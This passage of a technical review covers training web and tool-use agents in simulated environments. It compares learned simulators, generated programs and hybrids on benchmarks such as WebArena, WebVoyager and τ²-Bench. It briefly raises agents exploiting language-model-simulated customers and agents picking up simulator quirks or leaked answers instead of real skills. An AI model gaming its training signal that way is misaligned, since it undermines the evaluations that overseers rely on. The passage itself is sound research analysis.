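The expert sessions turn part of this training into imitation. Suppose four attempts in a group are recorded successes and the other four are imagined failures. The average reward is 0.5, so each recorded session gets an advantage of +1 and each imagined one gets −1. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat the recorded actions, although it did not choose them. The expert sessions also come from the dataset NNetNav was originally trained on, so the agent may have been relearning some of the same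 examples.

Ding and colleagues trained one agent and one simulator for WebArena and another pair for WebVoyager. The WebArena simulator learned from recordings of the sites used in the test. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that an agent can practise for websites the simulator has learned from than for new ones. Xiao and colleagues had collected WebWorld's browsing data from the open web to cover a wider range of sites.

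### DynaWeb's results

DynaWeb's agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, about twice the starting agent's 15.8%. The table compares it with other small agents, most of them also based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Agent | How it learned or chose actions | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No training on web tasks | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| NNetNav, the starting agent | Imitating recorded sessions | 15.8% | 28.5% |
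| Go-Browse | Imitating successes found by exploring sites | 22.3% | 29.4% |
| Lookahead | Comparing predicted pages before each action | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| WebRL | Reinforcement learning on sessions from real environments | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb | Imagined and expert sessions | 31.0% | 35.4% |

All the figures are averages over websites, so a site with few tasks counts as much as one with many. The WebVoyager averages cover 13 sites. DynaWeb's 38.7% in the column "All Rec" is its score on a single site, the recipe collection Allrecipes, not its overall score.

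The most informative comparison is with WebRL, whose agent collected its experience by acting in the environment itself, while DynaWeb's agent practised only on predictions and existing recordings. DynaWeb still scored 4.3 points higher than WebRL on WebArena and 4.6 points higher on WebVoyager.

Other agents scored higher than DynaWeb on some sites. On WebArena's map tasks, DynaWeb scored 17.8% and WebRL scored 19.1%. On the live arXiv site, which hosts research papers, DynaWeb scored 45.7%, which was better than the starting agent but below WebRL's 50.4%. On the sports site ESPN, DynaWeb and WebRL tied at 19.8%, while GPT-4o scored 27.3%.

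Its worst result was on GitHub, where training lowered the agent's success rate from 14.1% to 11.2%, compared with 18.4% for WebRL and 26.4% for GPT-4o. Ding and colleagues attribute the weak results on GitHub and arXiv to tasks that need longer plans, offer many possible actions and involve fast-changing pages. Fang and colleagues' agent also got worse on GitHub. Its success rate was at least 39.0% after each round of real practice, but fell to 26.8% after training on imagined sessions. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but both are consistent with simulators working poorly for a site where so much depends on particular files, projects and numbers.

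### How long to imagine, and with which simulator

Ding and colleagues trained agents with different limits on the length of imagined sessions. Agents did best when these sessions averaged four to five steps. Shorter sessions let them practise too little of a task, and in longer ones the simulator's errors accumulated. Janner and colleagues found the same trade-off with simulated robots, although the best length was different.

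The simulator of Fang and colleagues also got worse as a session went on. GPT-4o rated how well the predicted pages made sense overall, and the average score was 73% for the first page and about 45% from the third page on. The imagined sessions ran for up to seven steps, so the agent may have done much of its practice on poor predictions.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the simulator needed training of its own. They had made it from GPT-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, so they used the original model to predict the pages instead. The agent's score fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. The starting agent's WebVoyager score was almost the same as that 28.6%, so practice with the untrained simulator barely changed performance on live websites.

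On WebArena, the agent trained with this poorer simulator still beat the starting agent by about 5 points. Some or all of that gain may have come from the expert sessions. Those sessions were also essential to the full system, because an agent trained only on imagined pages tended to do worse than one that had only imitated recordings.

### How far to trust the comparisons

DynaWeb's lead over WebRL is small compared with the differences caused by how researchers run and score these tests. Ding and colleagues list GPT-4o at 14.3% on WebArena, Xiao and colleagues measured 26.6%, and Wizwand's *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists 31.5%. The score can depend on the software that connects the model to the browser, the wording of the model's instructions and the choice of tasks.

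The WebVoyager score of the starting agent, NNetNav, is also uncertain. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* cites 35.2%, while Ding and colleagues measured an average of 28.5%. DynaWeb's 35.4% is only 0.2 points above the higher figure. The 28.5% is the fairer baseline because Ding and colleagues tested both agents themselves and left out sites they could not reach. But the two NNetNav scores differ by 6.7 points, about as much as the 6.9-point gain from training.

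Automatic scoring adds further uncertainty. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that when people reviewed the results of GPT-5.5-based agents on all 165 tasks, correcting the scores raised success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 points. The checking program can reject a correct answer because of its format or because the agent kept acting after finishing the task. If DynaWeb's training taught its agent to stop sooner or to answer in the expected format, its score could rise without any improvement in how it uses websites. Scoring errors could also have hidden part of its improvement.

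An independent team could resolve much of the doubt about DynaWeb's lead over WebRL by training both from the same starting agent, with the same recordings and browser software, and having people check the results. DynaWeb's 15-point gain over its starting agent on WebArena is more convincing than that lead, but it combines the effects of imagined practice, expert sessions and further training.

### Agents in late 2026

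All these scores are well below those of the best current agents. WebTactix is first on Steel.dev's list of published WebArena results, with 74.3%. It runs on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model with about 685 billion parameters. *cotomi Act* (2026) describes an agent that reached 75.7% on the full benchmark and 80.4% on a subset of 179 tasks, on which people had scored 78.2%. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, agents using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score of 62.3%.

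Small agents have improved too. Wizwand lists Qwen3.5-9B at 31.0% on WebArena before additional training, the same score as DynaWeb's agent after training. A version trained for web tasks reached 41.5%. On WebVoyager, Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager* lists the open model MolmoWeb-8B at 78.2% and an agent based on GPT-5 at 90.6%.

These newer agents use different models and methods, so their scores don't count against training on imagined pages. But it's unclear whether such training would still help an agent that starts out much stronger. None of the four projects began with an agent that could complete 40% of the tasks on WebArena or WebVoyager. A weak agent can gain a lot from learning to search, use menus and stop at the right time, and a rough imitation of a website may be good enough to teach those skills. A stronger agent already has them, and its remaining failures may depend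 on details that the simulator gets wrong.

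## Can a simulator replace the real environment altogether?

Agents have learned to shop online, handle office tasks and search the web by practising only in simulators. On some tests they matched or beat agents that had practised in the real environment. But researchers still used recordings of real interaction to train the simulators or to write their instructions.

### How DreamGym works

DynaWeb mixes real expert sessions into the agent's training. DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues at Meta introduced in November 2025, can train an agent by reinforcement learning on simulated steps alone.

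The simulator works with simplified text. For an online shop, it lists the page's elements and leaves out the headers and tags of the source code. It bases each prediction on the current page, the agent's action, the session so far, the task, and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. To find similar steps, the program turns each page and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the stored steps with the closest lists. The store starts with real recordings and grows as the agent practises. The simulator reasons about what the action should cause, then writes the next page and the reward.

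Chen and colleagues made the simulator from Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger language model first wrote an explanation for each recorded step. The simulator then learned to minimize

−log P(explanation | inputs) − log P(next page | inputs, explanation)

The first term trains it to explain the effect of an action, and the second trains it to write a page that fits the explanation.

The model that wrote the explanations was given the task and told whether the session had succeeded, so its explanations may teach the simulator to favour the expected route. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent has to find the message Jack wrote with the first April 2023 commit (a saved change to a software project). When the agent clicks on a "Total Commits" badge, the simulator's reasoning labels this "the intended action", and the simulator displays a list of commits. Two entries have the same number,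 1144, which would not happen on a real page. When the agent clicks on 1144, the simulator opens the entry that the task requires, with a made-up message.

DreamGym also invents tasks. It first measures how useful each existing task is to the current agent:

value = average of (reward − mean reward)²

If all eight of the agent's attempts succeed or all eight fail, the value is 0. One success gives 0.11, and four give the maximum of 0.25. The simulator then writes harder variations of the tasks with the highest values. A limit on the share of invented tasks keeps the original ones in use.

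Both the reasoning and the invented tasks helped. On WebShop, an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% without the reasoning and to 57.3% without the invented tasks. On WebArena tasks, removing either one reduced the success rate from 13.3% to 7.3%.

### No real steps against 80,000

Chen and colleagues compared agents that practised only in the simulator with agents that took 80,000 steps in the real environment. For this purpose, the "real" environments were WebShop, the household game ALFWorld and WebArena's copies of websites. The table gives the success rates of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, using GRPO for both kinds of practice:

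| Test | Imitating 20,000 recorded steps | Practising for 80,000 real steps | Practising only in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 35.1% | 65.0% | 63.9% |
| ALFWorld | 68.0% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| WebArena-Lite | 5.5% | 6.1% | 9.1% |

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other agents and with PPO, for six comparisons per test. On WebShop, simulated practice did better than real practice in two of the six and was 1.7 points behind on average. On ALFWorld, it did worse in all six, by an average of 5.6 points. They call the results on both tests "on par" with real practice, which is fair for WebShop but overstates the ALFWorld results. Imitating recordings did about as well as DreamGym on ALFWorld. On WebShop, imitation was far behind, so the simulated practice must have taught the agent a good deal that the recordings alone did not.

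DreamGym won all six comparisons on WebArena-Lite, with success rates from 9.1% to 14.5%. The paper's text contradicts its table by reporting "success rates exceeding 30%". Chen and colleagues may have meant relative improvement, since DreamGym beat the best alternative for each agent by at least 37% in relative terms. Both the sentence and the table remain in the version published at ICLR 2026.

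The relative improvement sounds large because the scores are so low. The agent in the table completed 15 of 165 tasks after training in DreamGym, against 10 after real practice. The real practice was also handicapped, because Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once, one per server, and had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. They trained on every session, including some that failed to run properly and others that WebArena's checking program misjudged. WebRL, which also learned from sessions in real environments, scored 26.7% on WebArena in tests by Ding and colleagues. The test set-ups differed, but the size of the gap suggests that DreamGym beat a weak version of real practice.

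The "zero" also covers only the agent's own practice, not the real sessions used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues trained it on 3,600 recorded sessions from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. Many of the WebArena sessions came from the best agents on a public leaderboard. At about ten steps per session, that is between 36,000 and 52,000 real steps for each environment, roughly half as many as the agents in the comparison took.

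The saving is still real, because many of the recordings already existed and researchers can reuse a finished simulator for as many agents as they like. The simulator may also need fewer recordings than it was given, since an agent trained with a version that had learned from only 10,000 WebShop steps succeeded more than half the time. Agents that practised first in the simulator and then for 5,000 steps in the real environment usually did better than agents that practised in only one of the two.

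Some of what the agents learned carried over to other sites. After practising in the simulated WebShop, they did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated real WebArena sessions. But agents that had practised on either web environment did much worse on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### A simulator without any training

DreamGym's simulator had to learn each environment from thousands of recordings. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) instead used OpenAI's general-purpose models o4-mini and GPT-5 without further training. Its system, Simia, gives the model a list of the software's tools, the rules for using them, the format of the responses and one example session. The model then answers the agent as the software would.

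For instance, an agent working for an airline may look up a customer whose record is not in the simulator's prompt. The simulator reasons that the record is missing and that it must write a plausible one. It invents an address, a date of birth and a payment card, and includes the reservation mentioned earlier in the conversation.

Li, Inan and colleagues used Simia in two ways. In the first, the model writes an entire session at once, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' responses. A program then repairs formatting errors and discards sessions that use nonexistent tools. The researchers expanded about 5,000 existing airline and retail sessions to 90,000 this way, and 76 office sessions to 30,000.

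Training Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to imitate these simulated sessions raised its score on τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for an airline and a shop, from 23.8% to 49.3%. Training on the original 5,000 sessions alone raised it to only 35.7%. Part of this advantage comes from having more sessions, but with equal numbers of each, the simulated sessions still gave better results on τ²-Bench and about the same results on two other sets of tests.

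These results do not show how much the simulated tools helped, because the models that wrote the tool responses also wrote the agent's side of each session. Those models are much better agents than the small one in training (on τ²-Bench, o4-mini scores 63.2% and GPT-5 scores 67.6%), so the small agent could have gained mainly from imitating their decisions.

The second use avoids this problem, because the agent chooses its own actions. After each one, o4-mini writes the software's response, and at the end it gives a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on tasks in a single office application, then tested it on tasks that needed two or three. The agent had already learned from simulated sessions, and they compared further practice in the simulator with the same kind of practice in the benchmark's own software:

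| Further practice | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| In the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Agents trained in the simulator did slightly better than agents trained in the real environment. Nearly all the success rates published for this benchmark are multiples of 1/51 for one group of two applications and 1/55 for another group of three. If the groups contain 51 and 55 tasks, the agents trained in the simulator completed about two more tasks in one group and three more in the other, which could easily be chance.

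Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more useful error messages. In their example, the real software returns a short, fixed message when the agent fails to schedule something. The simulator's message specifies that the time overlaps with a lunch break, and the agent corrects its mistake. The simulator's message is more helpful here because the simulator is less faithful to the real software. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues offers another explanation, that simulated responses are more consistent than those of a noisy real environment. Adding fuller error messages to the real software during training would test the first explanation and make the comparison fairer.

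On τ²-Bench, practice in the simulator added only 1.7 points for one agent and 2.7 for another. These gains were not compared with gains from practice in the real environment, because τ²-Bench itself needs a language model to play the customer.

An untrained simulator that fills gaps with plausible details also has to stay consistent with what it invented. If the airline customer's card changes halfway through a session, the agent may learn to distrust a correct answer. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) introduces Trace2Env, which makes the simulator an agent. Before responding to an action, the simulator consults a "worldbook" and a lasting record of the session's state. It needs recordings of the original system, but no training or access to that system. In nine environments, it predicted single responses more accurately than ordinary prompting did and kept long sessions more consistent.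 The actions that agents chose in it were also more often valid when replayed in the real environment.

Memory alone does not help with situations that the simulator has no information about. Li, Wang and colleagues describe "hallucination drift" as a recurring failure of training only in a simulator. As the agent explores unfamiliar situations, the simulator's responses become less like those of any real environment. The agent keeps learning from these responses, with no real results to reveal the errors.

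### 4,000 simulated assistants' desks

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team also tested its simulator on OpenClaw, which was not part of the simulator's training. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that sorts email, manages calendars and files, and works in a browser.

The team started with a few real OpenClaw sessions and reduced each to the user's request and the starting state, including installed applications, accounts and files. It varied these to produce 4,000 simulated environments, each with written criteria for success. An agent with 35 billion parameters then practised in them for up to 50 turns per task.

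Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests of this kind of work. When the team used Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without simulator training, to imitate the environments, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the practice barely helped. Ding and colleagues also got much worse results with an untrained simulator. Simia's simulator worked without such training, perhaps because its tools return short, regular responses.

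The experiment is good evidence that a simulator can turn a few real sessions into useful practice. It doesn't show whether that practice was as good as training in OpenClaw itself, because the team did not train an agent there.

### What the simulator was told

For software tools, practice in the simulator improved the agent's score on Tool Decathlon only when the simulator had control instructions, as described earlier. The instructions made a larger difference on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks in services such as GitHub, Notion and Postgres databases. The agent scored 21.5 before practice, 24.6 after practice without the instructions and 33.8 after practice with them.

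With the instructions, the score on MCPMark's Notion tasks rose from 25.0 to 42.9, but scores stayed at 17.4 on GitHub tasks and at zero on one set of browser tasks. GitHub was also the site where the web agents of Ding and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues got worse.

The instructions came from real sessions. Strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, first solved tasks with the actual tools, and the team kept only the sessions that passed an automatic check. For each one, it gave the simulator three kinds of information:

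- the starting setup, including the available tools and how they were configured;
- a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of databases, users' permissions and which services were working;
- directions for each turn, including errors to introduce, results to hold back and the final state that counts as success.

In the ticket example, such a prompt would list the fares and free seats, have the simulator reject the first payment, and specify that the task ends with one paid economy ticket to St. Petersburg. The simulator would then have much of the information in the railway's database and a description of the right answer.

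This raises the worry that the agent got the answers from the simulator's output, or learned the simulator's quirks instead of useful skills. The Qwen Team replies that it tested the agent in real software, on tasks that were not in the training data. This is a strong reply, since neither leaked answers nor quirks would help there. But the simulator's success depended on facts that someone had first collected by using the real tools. The team also did not train an agent on the same tasks with the real tools, so there is no direct evidence that simulated practice beats real practice for this kind of work.

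### Learning to search an invented world

The team did make that comparison for web search. It had the simulator imitate a search engine for invented worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. In an invented world, the agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely than in an imitation of the real web to mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about the real world.

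The team built 1,000 such worlds, each in these steps:

1. Collect real documents on a subject and design a database based on them.
2. Fill the database with 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts. One has a smartphone market ranking for 2029, with real brands and made-up models.
3. Run a database query to get an answer, then write a question that leads to it.
4. Check that the facts look realistic and that nobody could find them with a real search.

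The simulator writes the search results and web pages around these facts, so it has a fixed record, which most simulated websites lack. Its instructions also require each search result to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent must open pages and combine several sources.

The test was WideSearch, which has 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table. Its main score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct (precision) with the share of the required entries that it found (recall):

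F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a table needs 100 entries and the agent supplies 50, of which 40 are correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53.

Practice in the invented worlds raised the smaller agent's item F1 from 34.0% to 50.3% and its score for complete rows from 13.7% to 24.2%. A much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 70.1% to 74.0% on items. Neither agent used a real search engine during this practice, so both had learned ways of searching that also work on the real web.

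### Did it beat live search?

The smaller agent reached only 45.6% when it practised with a live search engine. The Qwen Team concludes that training in a controlled simulation can work better than training in the real environment. The published comparison supports this, but it covers only the first 60 training steps, so the agent with live search might have caught up later.

The agents also practised on different material. A live search engine can't answer questions about an invented world, so the agent using it must have trained on other questions. Only the simulator was designed to withhold information, and this affected how the agents behaved. Both learned to search less, going from about 5 searches per task to 3.5. But the agent in the simulator learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0, while the agent with live search learned to open fewer, dropping to 1.5, because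 real search results often contained enough of the answer.

Researchers could separate the two effects by training an agent on the live search engine with its results shortened in the same way. If that agent did as well as the one trained in the simulator, the advantage would come from the harder exercise, which doesn't require a simulator. If it still did worse, the case for invented worlds themselves would be stronger.

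### Training the agent to predict

The agent itself can also be trained as a simulator. The Qwen Team trained an agent to predict what real environments had returned after recorded actions, without letting it use any tools. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its item F1 on WideSearch rose from 33.4% to 46.2%, about as high as the other agent got by practising with live search, which is another reason not to treat that agent's 45.6% as the limit of real practice. The agent also seemed to use its predictions when working on tasks. When its reasoning on Terminal-Bench included a prediction of what would happen next, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Before the training, when asked to set up a mailing list, it kept changing how the mail server routed messages, which could not work. Afterwards, it predicted that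 the server would reject the unknown address before checking the routing, and added the address to the list of known recipients. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewarding predictions that were close in meaning to the real result. The agents improved on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench without any reward for completing tasks.

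## Is it better to generate the environment as a working program?

For software that keeps its records in a database, such as a shop or a booking site, a generated program currently looks like a better training environment than a language model imitating the software. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained some agents in generated programs and others with a language model imitating the same software. The agents trained in programs scored higher on all three tests. The main reason seems to be better rewards, because code can check an agent's actions against the database. But generated programs contain many faults, and some environments are too open-ended to program.

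### Copying a website from screenshots

VeriEnv, a method by Chae and colleagues, copies websites from screenshots. Its coding agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, fills each copy's database with invented data, then opens the copy in a browser, looks for faults and fixes them. The agent also writes a script that resets the database to its starting state.

The coding agent also produces a set of Python commands that read the site's data directly. A language model uses these commands to write about 50 tasks per site, each with a program that works out the answer. One task on a copy of Apartments.com is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum rent of the first. The program looks up the cheapest listing, which confirms that the task is possible and provides the answer key. The agent in training can't use these commands, so it has to find the listing on the site's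 pages.

Two small agents attempted such tasks on 97 copied sites, and Chae and colleagues trained them to imitate their own successful attempts. The tests used other sites. Mind2Web-Online, the second test in the table, uses live ones:

| Agent | WebArena-Lite before | WebArena-Lite after | Mind2Web-Online before | Mind2Web-Online after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
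| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

On WebArena-Lite, the gains amount to 10 and 16 more tasks out of 165. Scores on both tests generally rose with the number of copied sites. Llama scored almost as high on Mind2Web-Online (24.1%) after training on existing recordings. Chae and colleagues attribute this to overlap between those recordings and the test.

In another experiment, agents trained only in copies of WebArena's sites improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that practises on the original sites. But PAE's tasks can be ambiguous, and it uses a model to judge the attempts. The result is therefore better evidence for using clear tasks and reliable scoring than for training on copies instead of the originals.

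The coding agent failed to produce a usable copy of 39 of the 136 sites it attempted. Four graduate students checked a sample of the finished copies and found that 90% of the tasks were possible, but only 76% of the checking programs correctly judged whether a task was complete. The most common cause of these errors was a reset that filled the database with different random data, which left the answer key out of date.

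A program can also be wrong about the site it copies. Screenshots of a railway's website may not show what happens when someone tries to pay without choosing a tariff, so the coding agent has to guess. If it wrongly allows the payment, the copy will accept it every time, and the checking program will find a paid ticket in the database and confirm the purchase. The check can establish only that the agent being trained succeeded under the copy's rules.

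### Repairing generated websites

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often faults make a generated website useless for practice. They had a language model generate 500 sites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, from written descriptions. The sites had 12.4 defects each on average, of four kinds:

- **Structural:** a link leads to a page that doesn't exist.
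- **Semantic:** a price field contains "TBD".
- **Consistency:** a product costs $49 on one page and $59 on another.
- **Feasibility:** the "Add to cart" button doesn't respond to clicks.

Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. One impossible task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The link to the cart was broken, and "Add to cart" changed the page without changing the database. The check required an order marked as placed, but no button could place one. An agent trained on this task would fail whatever it did, and the training algorithm would count sensible clicks as mistakes.

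The repair system first uses ordinary code to check links and data types. Four GPT-4 verifiers then look for subtler faults. When one finds a fault, it alerts the verifiers whose areas the fault could affect, so a missing page triggers a recheck of the tasks that need it. The system repairs the faults and repeats the process until it can find a sequence of actions that completes each task.

The repairs took 18 minutes per site on average. They reduced the defects to 3.3 per site and raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% after code checks alone. A separately written checker put the share at 92.9%, so the improvement was not limited to the repair system's own test.

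Zhang and colleagues then used PPO to train a very small policy, with under 10 million parameters. The reward at each step is

success + 0.5 × change in progress − 0.2 × rejected update − 0.01

Success is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Progress is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the agent has met so far. A rejected update is a change that breaks the database's rules. If the seven conditions in the train ticket task had equal weight, meeting one more would earn the agent 0.5/7 − 0.01, or about 0.06. The agent can therefore learn from an attempt that fails only at the payment page.

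They tested the policy outside the generated sites, on 180 WebArena tasks, WebShop and MiniWoB++:

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repairs clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, the gain from repairs without progress rewards is within the margin of error.

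To find out which defects matter most, Zhang and colleagues put them back into repaired sites and trained new agents. Semantic defects were the most common, but many did little harm because an agent can often finish a task despite some placeholder text. Feasibility defects were less common but reduced success the most, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to whether an environment is fit for training.

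### Tasks built around the rules

An environment can work perfectly and still teach little if nothing in it ever goes wrong for the agent. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, generate tasks in which the agent is likely to run into a rule. Three language-model agents do the work:

1. **The Architect** writes a set of business rules and turns them into database triggers, which are small programs that run whenever a record changes. A trigger can block a ticket sale on a full train, however the agent attempts it.
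2. **The Set Designer** fills the database so that a limit is close. If a train has 100 seats, it marks 99 as sold.
3. **The Explorer** plays both a customer and a consultant. If the customer wants two seats and the trigger blocks the sale, the consultant suggests another train. The database at the end of their session becomes the target.

The system then writes a task description that gives the customer's goal but not the solution. The agent in training succeeds if its final database matches the target, apart from details such as timestamps. The distance between the two databases is the number of rows that appear in only one of them. An agent that buys a business ticket instead of an economy one is at least two rows away, because the business ticket appears only in its database and the economy ticket appears only in the target.

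Every task has at least one solution, since the Explorer has already carried it out. But an exact match can be too strict. If the customer would accept either of two trains and the description doesn't specify which, the check accepts only the one in the target.

Zeng and colleagues produced about 20,000 tasks and tested agents on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 started at 40.7%. It reached 62.7% after imitating about 3,000 successful sessions from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.2, then 79.5% after reinforcement learning in the generated environments. Imitating 20,000 sessions alone gave 77.5%. For an agent a quarter of the size, imitation alone did slightly better than the combination, at 72.1% compared with 71.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore helped about as much as imitating another 17,000 good sessions. The customers in this training were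 still language models, which an agent can learn to exploit.

### The same tasks in a program and in a simulator

Wang and colleagues started with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 create 1,000 environments. For each environment, the model generated a set of tasks, then designed a database to support them and wrote the code. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The agent calls the tools directly and never sees a web page.

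They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 526 of these environments. For comparison, they trained the same agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 making up the tools' responses. They also tried three ways of scoring attempts in the programs. The table averages the results for the three agents on BFCLv3, which tests the use of software tools, on τ²-Bench, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services:

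| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 26.3% | 7.1% |
| Simulator | 58.6% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| Program; a model scores the session | 57.6% | 24.4% | 9.3% |
| Program; code checks the database | 60.2% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Program; a model scores the session and sees the database check | 66.9% | 31.7% | 10.1% |

When a model scored the sessions unaided, the programs did about as well as the simulator, so exact records alone seem to have helped little. The large gains came only when the scoring model also received the database changes.

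Two of the sessions show why the combination works. In one, the agent added an item to a duplicate event that it had created by mistake. Every tool call succeeded, so a model reading the session could have wrongly passed the agent, but the database showed that the original event had not changed. In the other, the database looked the same before and after, so a strict check of the database would have failed the agent, although the session showed that it had done its task.

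A simulator has no database to check, though control instructions like the Qwen Team's are a partial substitute. Wang and colleagues also did not train GPT-5 to act as a simulator, and the lack of such training was a handicap in experiments by Ding and colleagues and by the Qwen Team. Wang and colleagues do not state that the two kinds of training had equal computing budgets. There still seems to be no comparison of generated programs with a trained simulator that uses the same agent, tasks and budget for both.

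The programs were useful despite their faults. Two language models reviewed 100 of them, found bugs in 74% and 83%, and judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked. Variety also mattered, since training on only 10 environments made the smallest agent much worse, while training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further.

### Cost, breadth and resemblance

| | Generated program | Learned simulator |
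|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Software whose rules a model can write as code | Also search engines and other open-ended services |
| Cost | About $0.57 for a set of tools or $3.60 for a website, then little to run | A model call for every response |
| Consistency | Exact records; bugs recur in the same way | May contradict earlier responses |
| Rewards | Code can check the database, though the check may be faulty | Usually a model's judgement |
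| Resemblance to a real site | Limited to what the screenshots or description reveal | Can pick up unwritten behaviour from recordings |

Programs are much cheaper to run than a language model that simulates the environment. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns in each training step, so a simulator might have to write more than 20,000 responses per step. With programs, they needed a language model only to score the attempts, which cost about $1.80 per step. Zhang and colleagues' system ran 1,820 attempts an hour, compared with 210 when a language model produced every response.

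Learned simulators can cover a wider range of environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that programs suit only environments that someone can specify in code, so it is impractical to build a search engine this way. Chae and colleagues had trouble copying sites built around documents or video, such as arXiv and YouTube, and suggest using dummy files in the copies. Even ordinary data can look strange in a copy. For example, their version of Discogs, a site for record collectors, has a release called "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network".

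An agent can also update a program from experience. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes WorldCoder, an agent that writes a Python model of its environment while interacting with it and edits the code when it moves to a new environment. A similar method could correct a copy of a railway site after a payment fails on the real one, and a person could read the correction.

### Code for the facts, a language model for the words

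Hybrid systems use code where exact records matter and a generative model for the rest. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, divide each step in two:

next state = code(current state, action)

new text = language model(next state)

On a railway site, the code would store the fares and seat availability, and the language model could write the station guides. The model has to fill in fixed fields, which limits what it can change. In a card game that Feng and colleagues built, the model generates a card's name, description and effects, but the game carries out only effects that its code recognizes.

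The program can also keep places the same without storing them. It turns a location into a number that fixes the language model's random choices, so a visitor who returns to a planet gets the same description. This works only if the model doesn't change. The systems are demonstrations for people to explore, so they provide no evidence about how well agents learn in them.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents in a hybrid of code and a language model. In their repaired sites, code handles scrolling, typing and moving between pages. When the agent does something that changes the records, such as placing an order, the language model proposes the change and code checks it against the database's rules. Without that check, the share of changes that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agents' success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

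*Code World Model* (2026) applies the same division to video. A coding agent keeps the state of the world in code and turns it into a rough guide video, and a video model generates the finished frames from that guide. A locked door can then stay locked in the code while out of view, although the video model could still draw it open.

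## How is a simulator's faithfulness measured?

Researchers have no single accepted measure of faithfulness, which is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the real environment. Some compare the predicted page with the real one. Others check whether a whole session would have ended the same way in the real environment, or whether an agent makes the same choices there as in the simulator. These measures can disagree, because a predicted page may be almost identical to the real one but lack a button the agent needs.

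| Measure | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Is the prediction identical to the real response? | Treats harmless and serious differences alike |
| Judge with a rubric | How well does it match the real response on several criteria? | The judge may not know which detail the agent needs |
| Real-or-simulated test | Can a judge tell which response is real? | A convincing response can be wrong |
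| Replay | Do actions from a simulated session also succeed in reality? | The replayed agent can't adapt |
| Agent behaviour | Is the agent as likely to take the same action? | The answer depends on the agent |
| Agent ranking | Do agents finish in the same order in both? | Every agent's score may be too high |

### Matching the text

Exact match is the strictest of these measures. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to test the simulator Word2World in five text environments. The simulator received the real history of a session and the agent's next action, and its prediction counted as correct only if both the text and the task-completion signal matched those of the real environment. After training on recorded sessions, a model with 7 billion parameters was right 99.9% of the time in the household game ALFWorld, but only 48.9% of the time on StableToolBench, where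 software tools return free text.

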